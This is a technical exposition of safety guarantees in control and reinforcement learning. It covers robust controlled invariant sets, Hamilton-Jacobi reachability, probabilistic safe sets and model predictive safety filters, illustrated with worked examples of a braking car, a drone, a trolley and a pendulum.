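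The strategy $\beta$ is a rule for reacting, so the opponent sees the current action before it chooses the current disturbance. This is why "for every strategy there is a control signal" avoids the problem that a similar order caused with the cart. Often, seeing the action first doesn't help the opponent. If the action and the disturbance enter the dynamics as separate terms, as Fisac and colleagues assume, the best action does not depend on the disturbance and either player could move first with the same result, which is *Isaacs' condition*. It fails for the cart because the controller's best action depends entirely on the wiring.

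For the car, $V = p - v^2/8$. At 40 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, $V$ equals −10, so in the worst case the car would stop 10 metres past the wall's position. The real car would stop 6.7 metres before the wall.

Such a formula is rarely available, so one usually has to compute $V$ numerically. Let $V(x,t)$ be the value of a game that runs only from time $t$ to a final time $T$. It satisfies the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*

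$$0 = \min\left\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\ \min_{d \in \hat{\mathcal D}(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\, f(x,u,d) \right\}, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The condition on the right sets the worst value of $l$ to its present value when no time is left. The computation starts from this condition and runs backwards in time.

Inside the braces, $l - V$ cannot be negative, because the lowest value over a period that includes the present is at most the present value. The other entry is the rate at which $V$ changes along the trajectory when both players act optimally. The term $\partial V/\partial t$ accounts for the shrinking time left for harm. The rest accounts for the motion of the state, with the gradient $\partial V/\partial x$ showing which directions are safer. The total rate cannot be negative either, because the controller would then be getting less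 safe even with its best action.

Because the smaller of the two entries is zero, every state falls under one of two descriptions. Either $V = l$, and the worst moment is now, or $V$ is lower than $l$, and best play on both sides keeps $V$ constant until the worst moment arrives. (At points where $V$ has a kink and no gradient, mathematicians interpret the equation in a generalised sense, as a "viscosity solution".)

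The formula for the car passes this test. Over a long horizon $\partial V/\partial t$ is zero, and the gradient of $p - v^2/8$ has components 1 and $-v/4$. Under full braking the rate is $-v + vb/4$. The opponent picks $b = 4$, which makes the rate zero, as required for a moving car. Coasting would give $-v$, so braking is the maximising action. Fisac and colleagues call the policy that always takes the maximising action the *optimal safe policy*, and they need to impose it only at the edge of the set. With the real brake of 6, the rate under full braking is $v/2$, so the car gains margin while it brakes.

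The backward computation converges as the game gets longer. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 18 metres if the game lasts 1 second, 32 for 2 seconds, 42 for 3, 48 for 4 and 50 for 5. The distance stays at 50 metres for longer games because the car has stopped by then.

### The same computation on a finite list of states

If there are finitely many states and actions, no differential equation is needed. Yang and colleagues define their feasible zone $Z$, a set of state-action pairs, by two conditions. Every state that appears in $Z$ satisfies the constraints, and for every pair $(x,u)$ in $Z$, every state in $\hat f(x,u)$ also appears in $Z$ with at least one action. The states that appear in a feasible zone form a feasible safe set.

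To find the largest zone, they give each pair a number $G(x,u) = \gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, when the controller delays it as long as possible and each next state is the worst in the model's set. If a violation can never be forced, $N$ is infinite and $G$ is zero. These numbers satisfy what the paper calls the *risky Bellman equation*,

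$$G(x,u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ violates a constraint,} \\ \gamma\, \max_{x' \in \hat f(x,u)}\ \min_{u'}\ G(x',u') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the second line, the controller commits to $u$, the worst next state $x'$ follows, and the controller sees $x'$ before choosing $u'$. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its original size. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it.

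Here is an example with five states. A walking robot stands on a slope at a height of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and height 0 is under water, which is the only violation. Climbing from 1, 2 or 3 takes it up one level if its feet grip and down one level if they slip, and the designers do not know which will happen. Resting at 1 or 2, where the slope is steep, makes it slide down one level. At 3 it can rest without moving, and at 4 it stays put whatever it does. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $G = 0$ everywhere at the start, the sweeps give:

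| Height and action | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, either action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, climb | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, climb | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, rest | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3, climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3, rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, either action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third sweep, the robot climbing from height 2 may end up at 1 or 3. The better action had the value 0.5 at height 1 and 0 at height 3 in the previous sweep. The worst case is therefore 0.5, which discounting halves to 0.25. A fifth sweep changes no values, since the robot can always rest at height 3. The feasible safe set is therefore {3, 4}, and the zone also excludes climbing from 3. The value 0.125 is $0.5^3$, because three slips in a row would put the robot in the water.

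Stopping early would be dangerous here, because after two sweeps both actions at height 2 still have the value 0, and the set would wrongly include that height. If we start from $G = 1$ everywhere, stopping early can wrongly exclude safe states instead, but the value of resting at height 3 then only halves with each sweep and never reaches exactly zero.

If the robot's feet in fact always grip, it can climb out from heights 1 and 2. Seven of the eight pairs above water are then safe, and the exception is resting at height 1. The robust zone contains three of those seven.

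### Less uncertainty never costs any states

Suppose two uncertain models satisfy $\hat f_1(x,u) \subseteq \hat f_2(x,u)$ for every state $x$ and action $u$, so $\hat f_1$ is less uncertain. Then the maximal feasible safe set under $\hat f_1$ contains the one under $\hat f_2$.

To prove this, let $S$ be the maximal set under $\hat f_2$. For each $x$ in $S$ there is an action $u$ with $\hat f_2(x,u) \subseteq S$. Since $\hat f_1(x,u) \subseteq \hat f_2(x,u)$, it lies in $S$ too. So $S$ is a feasible safe set under $\hat f_1$, and the maximal set under $\hat f_1$ contains $S$ because it contains every such set. Yang and colleagues use this argument to show that their zones can only expand as data make the model more precise.

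Reducing the model's uncertainty never shrinks the feasible safe set, but it does not always enlarge it. If the designers learn that the car's braking deceleration is at most 6 m/s², the interval shrinks from [4, 8] to [4, 6] and the set does not change. If they learn instead that it is at least 5 m/s², the boundary moves to $v^2/10$, and 40 metres are enough to stop from 20 metres per second. If the aim is to enlarge the set, a test is worth its risk only if it can rule out outcomes that are currently the worst case.

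The result also explains why well-calibrated models are safe. The real system is a model with a single next state for each state-action pair, and a well-calibrated model includes that state among its possible next states. So the robust set lies inside the true maximal feasible safe set, and actions that keep the state in the robust set under the model also keep it there in the real system.

### When the model leaves out the truth

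With an interval from 6.5 to 8, the designers would compute the boundary $v^2/13$ and conclude that 30.8 metres are enough to stop from 20 metres per second. A car at that speed that starts braking 31 metres from the wall would then hit it at 5.3 metres per second, even with the brake fully pressed throughout.

A model's error can also be harmless. The interval from 4 to 5 excludes the true brake value of 6 but gives the same set as the interval from 4 to 8. Yang and colleagues state that, in general, an error is harmless if the worst next state in the model is at least as dangerous, measured by $G$, as the real one. This condition is harder to verify than it looks because it requires knowing which errors are on the safe side. That is obvious for a brake, but for a drone between a floor and a ceiling, an unexpected upward push is helpful near the floor and harmful near the ceiling.

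Fisac and colleagues found another way to weaken the requirement. For any $\alpha \ge 0$, the set where $V(x) \ge \alpha$ is robust controlled invariant. Since trajectories are continuous, the state can leave such a set only through its boundary. The disturbance bound therefore needs to be correct on only one of these boundaries for the safe policy to keep the state inside that set.

Suppose oil on the last 5 metres before the wall reduces the car's braking deceleration to 3 m/s² there, but the designers don't know this and still assume at least 4. A car that starts braking at the edge of the set $p \ge v^2/8$ can reach the oil at 6.3 metres per second. It then needs 6.7 metres to stop and has only 5. A car that always brakes by the time its margin $V$ is down to 10 metres never touches the oil, because it stops at least 10 metres from the wall. In practice the designers don't know where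 the model is wrong, so they can't tell how large a margin they need.

Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the failure on hardware. They assumed a disturbance of at most 2 metres per second squared in either direction, which was ample for their small drone in still air. Then they switched on a fan on the ground that blew towards the drone. Near the floor the bound no longer held, and the drone struck the ground repeatedly even though the safety policy was active. In a second flight, the controller checked the bound against incoming measurements and kept the drone away from the disturbed region.

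### When no safe set remains

Widening the bound protects against such errors, but widening it too far can leave no safe states. Suppose a drone at full thrust can accelerate upwards at 3 metres per second squared. If the model includes a constant downward push of 4, the drone accelerates downwards whatever the controller does. No state in the air is then safe, and the maximal feasible safe set is empty. The car's set would still contain every state in which the car stands still, even if the brake might not work at all, because a parked car stays parked.

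The feasible safe set can vanish abruptly as the required probability rises. Suppose the designers believe that the push on the drone has mean zero and standard deviation 1 at every state. A 95% bound allows for a push of 1.96, which leaves the drone some thrust in reserve. A 99.9% bound allows for 3.29, and the set becomes empty. Fisac and colleagues warn that a probability close to 1 may result in a small or even empty set. If the set is empty, the controller has no safe action to fall back on, so requiring a higher probability can leave the designers without any guarantee.

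If the feasible zone is empty under the initial model, the agent cannot learn, because it has nowhere to collect its first data. Yang and colleagues therefore require the initial model to have a nonempty feasible zone.

### Robust sets for learned dynamics

The bounds so far came from physics or from Gaussian processes. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, apply the same game to neural network models learned from data. They assume that the action enters the dynamics linearly, $\dot x = f_1(x) + f_2(x)u$, and train five networks on the same data. The average of the five is the nominal model. The drift $f_1$ and the gain $f_2$ have separate bounds, each equal to three standard deviations of the networks' predictions at each state.

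The action multiplies the uncertainty in the gain, so a stronger action creates more uncertainty. This interaction between the two players usually makes the game hard to solve, but Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the best action when all bounds are boxes around zero. If the gain is so uncertain that pushing in either direction might make things worse, the formula sets the action to zero, which was the only safe choice for the cart with the unknown wiring. A simpler method would replace the gain error with a fixed disturbance large enough for the strongest action, but the controller would then face the full uncertainty even when it did nothing.

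They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within $0.6\pi$ radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. Because the constraint only had to hold for that long, the resulting sets are not invariant. With 300 training samples, the set from their method lay entirely inside the true set, but the set from the average model alone, with no allowance for error, did not. The simpler method with the fixed disturbance gave a smaller set than theirs. A fourth method, *conformal prediction*, used the model's errors on 5,000 further samples to compute a bound that covers 95% of new errors. Its set was empty because it used one bound for all states, and the states where the model was least accurate determined that bound.

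They also tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a payload and had to stay inside a rectangle. When the robot started from two states that were safe under the average model, it left the rectangle even with that model's safety controller. It stayed inside when it started from two nearby states in the robust set. The allowance for error made a practical difference in these runs, but four runs are too few to establish a failure rate.

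The guarantee holds only if the real error lies within the bound at every state. Five networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, particularly far from the data, so the bound may be too small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may not accurately reflect the actual errors.

### Confidence at one state and over the whole set

The disturbance bound that Fisac and colleagues use holds with a chosen probability at each state separately. As with the band for the brake's strength, the probability that it holds at all states at once is lower, possibly much lower.

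Suppose the bound is correct with probability 0.95 at each of 25 states on the boundary of the set. The probability that it is correct at all of them is $0.95^{25}$, or about 28%, if the errors at these states are independent, and 95% if they are perfectly correlated. For a Gaussian process the probability is between these values, and closer to 95% when the kernel makes distant states strongly correlated. To reach 95% for all 25 states in the independent case, the bound must be correct with probability of about 99.8% at each state, which widens it from 1.96 to 3.08 standard deviations. For the drone with 3 metres per second squared in reserve, this widening alone would leave the set empty.

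Some of these errors are harmless. A brake that is stronger than the band allows doesn't cause a crash, so only the band's lower edge matters for the car. The probability that 25 independent values all lie above their lower edges is $0.975^{25}$, or about 53%, which is still far below 95%.

Confidence in the bound at a single state gives a guarantee only for the present moment. If the bound is correct at the current state with probability $q$, then with probability at least $q$, $V$ is not decreasing there under the safe policy. For a guarantee over all time, Fisac and colleagues need the probability that the bound holds on an entire boundary $V(x) = \alpha$. They report that numerical methods could efficiently evaluate such joint probabilities for only about 25 points at a time, and in their flights they checked the bound at the current state instead.

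The 95% guarantee from conformal prediction is even weaker because it is an average over the states in the sample. In a rarely visited region, the bound could fail far more often than 5% of the time. Conformal prediction still produced the most conservative set in the pendulum experiment, despite having the weakest guarantee.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes randomness in the system from uncertainty about what the data show. An $(N, \varepsilon)$-*probabilistic controlled invariant set* is a set of safe states such that, from each of them, some policy keeps the state in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for randomness in the system, which would remain even if the designers knew the system perfectly. A separate number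 $\eta$ is the confidence that what they inferred about the set from the data is correct.

The state has to remain in the set itself, so the guarantee applies again from every step at which the state is still there. The long-run safety that a given $\varepsilon$ guarantees therefore depends on the horizon $N$. With $N = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the system can remain safe for 100 steps with probability at least $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With $N = 1$ and the same $\varepsilon$, this lower bound is $0.95^{100}$, which is less than 1%.

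To find the largest such set, one starts with a candidate set $\Omega$, initially all safe states, and works backwards:

$$p_N(x) = \mathbf 1_\Omega(x), \qquad p_j(x) = \mathbf 1_\Omega(x)\, \max_u\, \mathbb E\left[\,p_{j+1}(x') \mid x,u\,\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_\Omega(x)$ is 1 inside $\Omega$ and 0 outside, so $p_0(x)$ is the best achievable probability of staying in $\Omega$ for $N$ steps. States where this probability is below $1 - \varepsilon$ are removed. The smaller set is harder to stay in, so the calculation has to be repeated on it until no more states are removed.

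When the dynamics are unknown, Hashimoto and colleagues replace each expectation with a cautious estimate, which is a regression estimate from data minus a multiple of its uncertainty. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in a list of known features, which lets them require joint confidence, meaning that the cautious estimates are correct for all states and actions at once.

The guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance, but the procedure uses the data to search for its set, so it tends to end at one that looks safer on those data than it is. The remedy is to test the final set once on fresh, independent data. With $\eta = 0.95$, a bad set passes this test with probability at most 5%, but bad sets can make up much more than 5% of those that pass. For example, if the designers test 90 bad sets and 10 good ones, and half of the good ones pass, they might accept 5 good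 sets and 4 or 5 bad ones.

### The price of planning for the worst

Yang and colleagues measure conservatism as the share of the true maximal feasible zone that their method recovers after the agent has gathered all the data it safely can. (By this measure, the robot on the slope starts at three sevenths, or 43%.) For a simulated pendulum on a grid, the prior model's predictions were exact in a small region and off by up to $r$ grid steps everywhere else. The method recovered 52% of the true zone with $r = 3$, but only 10% with $r = 4$. For a simpler system, a point mass that the agent pushes back and forth, it recovered the whole zone even with $r = 10$. But when the model was exact at only a single state and action, exploration ended at once, with 0.04% of the zone recovered. How much of the zone is lost to uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the system and on what the designers know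 at the start, so a figure from one benchmark is a poor guide to another.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, object that traditional worst-case methods are too conservative and hard to compute, and instead keep an expected cost within a budget. Their method sorts the possible models into levels by distance from the nominal model and weights the levels so that several together can count for more than the sum of their individual weights. Under certain conditions on the weights, meeting the budget this way is equivalent to meeting it under the worst model. However, the method gives up the invariant set, and violations remain frequent in the harder tests. When a simulated drone had to follow a path while disturbances altered its actions, the average violation rate was 0.81 with a standard algorithm and 0.64 with the new method added.

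The other drawback is the amount of computation. Solving the game numerically requires storing $V$ at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 values and four need 100 million. A drone that can move and turn freely has twelve state components (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), so it would need $10^{24}$ values. Fisac and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to update the disturbance bound and the safe set for a drone with two state components. If the time grew in proportion to the number of points, with 100 points for each added dimension, the same update would take 5.6 hours in four dimensions and more than six years in six.

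Uncertainty adds computation because each update has to search all possible next states. If these span 5 grid points along each dimension, there are 25 states to search in two dimensions and 15,625 in six.

A coarser grid takes less computation but makes the safety estimates more conservative. Hashimoto and colleagues subtract a correction from every estimated probability to allow for the gaps between grid points. The correction equals the number of features times the grid spacing times a constant that limits how fast the features change. With 20 features, a spacing of 0.01 and a constant of 1, the correction is 0.2. An action with an estimated 100% probability of being safe would then count as only 80% safe, and no state could meet a 95% requirement. Reducing the correction to 0.05 requires a spacing of 0.0025, which means 4 times as many points in each dimension and 256 times as many in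 four dimensions.

Designers can also leave some of the state out of the model. Fisac and colleagues modelled only the drone's altitude and vertical speed, and a separate on-board controller handled its sideways motion. This made a 2-second computation possible, but it left the drone vulnerable to an effect of the fan that the two-dimensional model did not include. The airflow forced the on-board controller to work harder to hold the drone in position, which disturbed the vertical motion.

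## Sets certified by planning a way back to safety

A grid over the drone's twelve state components would need $10^{24}$ values, most of them for states that the drone never visits. But a controller only has to check the system's current state. From that state, an optimiser can search for a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints under every modelled error and ends in a small *terminal set* of states already known to be safe. Finding a plan certifies the state. The certified set consists of all states from which such a plan exists, although nobody computes or stores its boundary.

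A *predictive safety filter* applies this test to the agent's actions. At each step, it searches for a plan that begins with the agent's proposed action. If there is none, it uses the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one. For the car, the terminal set can be the parked states, so a plan is a way to stop before the wall even if the brake is as weak as 4 metres per second squared.

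### The planning problem

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* considers a system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with a bounded disturbance $w_k$. The filter plans a path $z_0, \dots, z_N$ for a *nominal* state, which follows the model without the disturbance, along with nominal actions $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$. Feedback corrects the real system's drift from this path, so the action applied is $v_i + K(x - z_i)$. For a suitable matrix $K$, the error $x - z_i$ never leaves a bounded set $\Omega$ once inside it. The real states therefore stay in a tube of cross-section $\Omega$ around the planned path.

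Let $C$ be the safe state set, $U$ the set of admissible actions and $S_f$ the terminal set. Given the current state $x$ and the agent's action $u_{\text{agent}}$, the filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{z,\,v}\quad & \lVert u_{\text{agent}} - \tilde u \rVert, \qquad \tilde u = v_0 + K(x - z_0) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_{i+1} = A z_i + B v_i, \\
& z_i \in C \ominus \Omega, \quad v_i \in U \ominus K\Omega, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1, \\
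& z_N \in S_f \ominus \Omega, \\
& x - z_0 \in \Omega,
\end{aligned}
$$

and applies $\tilde u$. The expression $C \ominus \Omega$ stands for the points that remain in $C$ whatever element of $\Omega$ one adds to them. These *tightened* constraints leave room for the tube, and the ones on $v_i$ leave room for the feedback.

Suppose a trolley must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a platform. At each step it moves by the commanded distance, at most 0.5 metres either way, plus an error of at most 0.1 metres. Without feedback, the errors could add up to 1 metre over ten steps, so a ten-step plan would have to end exactly at the centre. With feedback gain $K = -0.5$, each step halves the trolley's existing deviation from the plan and adds at most 0.1 metres, so a deviation that starts within 0.2 metres stays within 0.2 metres. Planned positions must then be within 0.8 metres of the centre,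 and planned moves within 0.4 metres.

If $S_f = \Omega$, the plan has to end exactly at the centre. One-step plans certify only the positions within 0.6 metres of the centre, and two-step plans certify the whole platform. A third step still helps, because it lets the filter interfere less with the agent. If the trolley is at 0.9 metres and the agent wants to move it further out, a filter with two-step plans pulls it back by 0.4 metres, while one with three-step plans holds it still. No filter could interfere less here, because an error of 0.1 metres might take the trolley to the edge.

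Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the method to nonlinear models learned from data. Instead of using a tube of fixed width, they tighten the constraints further at each step of the plan. A constraint $a(x) \le 1$ becomes $a(x) \le 1 - \epsilon_i$ at step $i$, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}.$$

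The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can cancel a deviation, and a smaller $\rho$ means faster cancellation. The plan must also avoid states and actions where the model's set of possible errors is too large, so the filter lets the system enter poorly known regions only gradually.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging without passing the top by more than 5 degrees. Each 20-step plan had to end with the pendulum close to hanging again. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the tightening shrinks the terminal set's limit on the angle from 30 degrees to 18.6. At the same settings, a plan of more than about 57 steps would have no permitted angles left, so a longer horizon can make certification harder. After eight attempts the pendulum reached the top without violating any constraints, whereas the same learning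 policy violated them without the filter. The accompanying theorem shows that for every $\epsilon$ a small enough model error is tolerable, but it doesn't specify how small. They chose their settings by random simulation, so the safety of this example rests partly on sampling.

### Why one plan guarantees the next

A filter might find a plan and apply its first action, then find no plan at the next step. To rule this out, designers need *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the filter can compute a safe action now, it can compute one at every later step.

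1. The feedback keeps the error inside $\Omega$, so the new state lies in the tube around $z_1$.
2. The remaining states $z_1, \dots, z_N$ already satisfy the tightened constraints. They form a valid plan from the new state, except that it is one step too short.
3. The last state $z_N$ lies in $S_f \ominus \Omega$. If this set is controlled invariant for the nominal model and respects the tightened constraints, some nominal action keeps the state in it. Adding that action restores the plan to its full length.
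4. The optimiser therefore has at least one solution at the new state, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The filter doesn't have to use this plan, and it will usually find one closer to the agent's next proposed action. Under these conditions, the states from which the problem has a solution form a robust controlled invariant set, and therefore a feasible safe set in the full sense. For the car, the added action is to stand still.

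The third step fails if the terminal set is not invariant. In the pendulum example, the terminal set contains all states within 30 degrees of hanging with an angular speed of at most 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller switches the motor off. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards leaves this set before it swings back. It can do so without coming near the 60-degree limit on that side, so the set can be safe without being invariant. But if a plan ends at such a state, it may be impossible to extend the plan within the set, and the optimiser may find no plan at the next step.

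The filter then falls back on the last valid plan, applying its second action, then its third, with feedback corrections, and tries the optimiser again at each step. If the optimiser never finds a new plan, the system reaches the terminal set after $N$ steps and the terminal controller takes over. This fallback needs only the stored plan, so it can also be used when the optimiser runs out of time. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a variant in which the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter each time. The rest of the old plan guarantees that a solution exists, and the agent keeps some influence on the way to the terminal set.

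### Safe without being invariant

*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* defines a set $S$ inside the constraints as safe if there is a backup law that makes the following policy satisfy the constraints forever from every state in $S$: apply the agent's action if every possible next state lies in $S$, and otherwise apply the backup law. The state may leave $S$ while the backup law is applied, so designers can define a terminal set from expert knowledge and avoid the computationally demanding calculation of an invariant set.

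The scheme treats unknown parameters $\theta$ separately from the disturbance. Its tube consists of sets $X_0, \dots, X_N$, with $X_0$ containing the current state and $X_N$ inside $S_f$. For each step $l$ before the last, it requires

$$A(\theta)x + B(\theta)\kappa(x, v_l) + w \in X_{l+1} \quad \text{for all } x \in X_l,\ w \in W,\ \theta \in \Theta_k.$$

Here $W$ is the disturbance set, $\kappa$ is the feedback law, and $\Theta_k$ is the set of parameters still considered possible at step $k$. Every certified state remains certified as data shrink $\Theta_k$.

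Let $X_{\text{feas}}(\Theta_k)$ be the set of states from which this problem has a solution. The paper's main theorem is that $X_{\text{feas}}(\Theta_k) \cup S_f$ is a safe set under the definition above. The proof has two cases. From a state with a plan, the filter either keeps finding new plans or carries out the last one and reaches $S_f$. From a state in $S_f$ with no plan, the terminal controller acts immediately. $S_f$ has to be included separately because, without invariance, some of its states may have no plan that ends in $S_f$.

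A correct safety guarantee can still leave the agent permanently without control. Suppose the designers declare the car safe whenever it is at least 30 metres from the wall and no faster than 10 metres per second, with full braking as the backup. This declaration is correct, since even the weakest brake stops the car within 12.5 metres. The filter plans half a second ahead and lets the agent coast from 35 metres to 30 at 10 metres per second. From there, every action takes the car closer than 30 metres, so there is no plan, and the backup stops the car between 17.5 and 23.8 metres from the wall. The parked car is now outside both the terminal set and the set of states with a plan. It cannot reverse, so the agent never regains control. If the designers had instead used the invariant set of all states with $p \ge v^2/8$ and a speed of at most 10 metres per second, the agent could have continued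 towards the wall.

### A longer plan or a larger terminal set

If the terminal set contains only parked cars, a 3-second plan can certify speeds only up to 12 metres per second, because the weakest brake slows the car by at most 4 metres per second each second. A 5-second plan raises the limit to 20 metres per second. As with the implicit safe set with 2 seconds of braking, this limit comes from the horizon rather than the physics of the car.

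The agent's own limit is lower still, because its action takes up the first part of the plan. If the filter acts every half second and the agent chooses to coast, only 2.5 seconds remain for braking, so the agent can hold a speed of at most 10 metres per second. A car that starts at 12 metres per second is certified, but the filter has to brake it fully at once.

A longer horizon gives the optimiser more to compute at every step. The adaptive scheme was tested in simulation on chains of masses connected by springs and dampers, with a new action needed every 200 milliseconds. The optimiser took 6 milliseconds on average for three masses but 340 for eight, which is too slow for real-time use. However, the eight-mass system has 16 state components, far too many for a method that uses a grid.

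The other remedy is a larger terminal set. If it includes states where the car is moving at up to 10 metres per second with enough room to stop, a 3-second plan only has to slow the car to 10 metres per second. That certifies speeds up to 22 metres per second, given enough distance.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* enlarges the terminal set by adding the *convex hull* of states from which the optimiser has already found a plan. The convex hull contains every weighted average of those states. Adding it is valid if the planning problem is convex, because averaging two plans then gives a valid plan for the average of their starting states. For the car, a plan from 18 metres at 12 metres per second and a plan to stay parked at the wall together certify the midpoint, 9 metres at 6 metres per second. The railway crossing between 40 and 45 metres from the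 wall makes the problem non-convex, because the car may park at 39 metres or at 46 but not at the midpoint, 42.5, which is on the crossing.

If only the starting state of each plan is added, the enlarged terminal set is safe but may not be invariant, because the successors of the added states may be missing. To keep recursive feasibility, designers start from an invariant terminal set and also add the later nominal states of each plan. Every added state then has its successor in the enlarged set, because each plan ends in the old terminal set.

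The paper demonstrates both the filter and the growth on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper, using a model whose parameters are off by 20%. Position had to stay between −1 and 1, velocity between −0.4 and 1, and force between −2.5 and 2.5. From 600 measurements of the real system, the scheme computed an elliptical $\Omega$ that extends 0.15 in position and 0.29 in velocity. The feedback may need a force of up to 1.4, more than half of what is available, to keep the error inside $\Omega$. Plans therefore had to keep velocity between −0.11 and 0.71 and force between −1.1 and 1.1.

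The proposed actions followed two superimposed sine waves, chosen to produce informative data. Without the filter, they would have broken a constraint within the first few steps. With the filter and 20-step plans, the system stayed within the constraints, and the filter changed the actions only near the edge of the certified set. In a second run with 10-step plans, the terminal set grew from a small ellipse to a significant part of the state space within 115 steps. The example takes the 600 uniformly spread measurements as given, but on real hardware someone would have to collect them safely before the filter existed.

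Simulations of the adaptive scheme show how much the growth of the terminal set contributes compared with better knowledge of the parameters. The table gives the share of the safe state set from which a plan exists, estimated from 100,000 random states.

| System | Linear scheme of 2018 | Adaptive scheme at the start | After 30 seconds of data | With the terminal set enlarged too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
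| 3 masses | 38% | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| 8 masses | could not be computed | 24% | 48% | 53% |

Most of the gain came from narrowing the range of the spring constants, and the larger terminal set added 4 or 5 percentage points. The linear scheme did worse because it treats wrong parameters as a disturbance that can change at every step. The remaining 21% and 47% include states from which no controller could avoid a violation, so not all of the shortfall is due to caution.

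*Learning model predictive control*, which Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli developed for repeated tasks such as laps of a race track, also builds its terminal set from past trajectories, using the states that the system visited on earlier successful runs. If the system behaves the same way every time, the controller can replay the recorded actions from any of these states and finish the task again, so the states form an invariant set. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* describes its own growing set as conceptually similar, but a certified state needs no completed run because its plan already covers every modelled error. This guarantee depends on the error bounds being right, whereas the recorded set depends on the system being repeatable. A car that once stopped before a wall might hit it on a wet road with the same actions.

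### Terminal sets that the state may leave and re-enter

For a robot arm with nonlinear dynamics, designers can rarely compute a large invariant set exactly. They usually approximate one, often with a neural network, and the result is seldom exactly invariant. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker properties that would still be enough for a planner.

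Let $B_j(S)$ be the set of states from which the system can reach $S$ in exactly $j$ steps without violating a constraint, with $B_0(S) = S$. A set $S$ is controlled invariant if $S \subseteq B_1(S)$. The wider classes allow the state to leave $S$ temporarily. In the table, $N$ is the planning horizon.

| Class | Condition | Planner for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Control invariant | $S \subseteq B_1(S)$ | ordinary terminal constraint |
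| Up-to-$N$-step | $S \subseteq B_K(S)$ for one $K$ from 1 to $N$ | receding constraint |
| Within-$N$-step | $S \subseteq B_1(S) \cup \dots \cup B_N(S)$ | parallel plans |
| Back-and-forth-$N$-step | $B_k(S) \subseteq B_N(S)$ for one $k$ from 0 to $N-1$ | terminal constraint with fallback to the last plan |
| Back-and-forth-within-$N$-step | $B_r(S) \subseteq B_{r+1}(S) \cup \dots \cup B_N(S)$ for one $r$ from 0 to $N-1$ | parallel plans |

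For example, an aircraft that cannot hover might circle through four safe points, A, B, C and D, one per step. The set {A, B} is not invariant, because the aircraft must fly on from B to C. But the aircraft is back in the set one step after A and three steps after B, so the set is within-3-step invariant. It is not up-to-3-step invariant, because no single number of steps up to 3 brings the aircraft back to the set from both points.

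An ordinary planner with a three-step horizon fails at A, because three steps later the aircraft is at D, outside the set. The parallel planner solves $N$ problems, each of which requires the state to be in $S$ at a different step. At A, the problem for the first step has a solution, because the aircraft will be at B, which is in $S$. At least one problem also has a solution at each of the other three points. If several problems have solutions, the planner uses the one that requires the state to be in $S$ at the latest step. The receding planner solves only one problem. It requires a particular planned state to be in $S$, and this state comes one step closer each time the planner runs. It also tries to end the plan in $S$, and when it succeeds, the requirement moves back towards the end of the plan.

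An earlier paper claimed that within-$N$-step invariance was enough for the receding planner. Lunardi and colleagues correct this, because the planned state in $S$ can change from one step to the next, and the new state may need a different number of steps to return.

These results assume an exact model with no disturbance, and they don't make the sets easier to compute exactly. Lunardi and colleagues expect that an approximate set is more likely to belong to one of the wider classes than to be invariant, but they did not test this thoroughly, and they say that the theorems' assumptions cannot be guaranteed in practice. They therefore add a *safe abort*: when planning fails, the robot continues to the last planned state in $S$, then follows a separately computed trajectory to a standstill. This requires that the robot can stop within a fixed number of steps from every state in $S$ and that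 the computer finds the stopping trajectory in time, but it doesn't require $S$ to have any kind of invariance.

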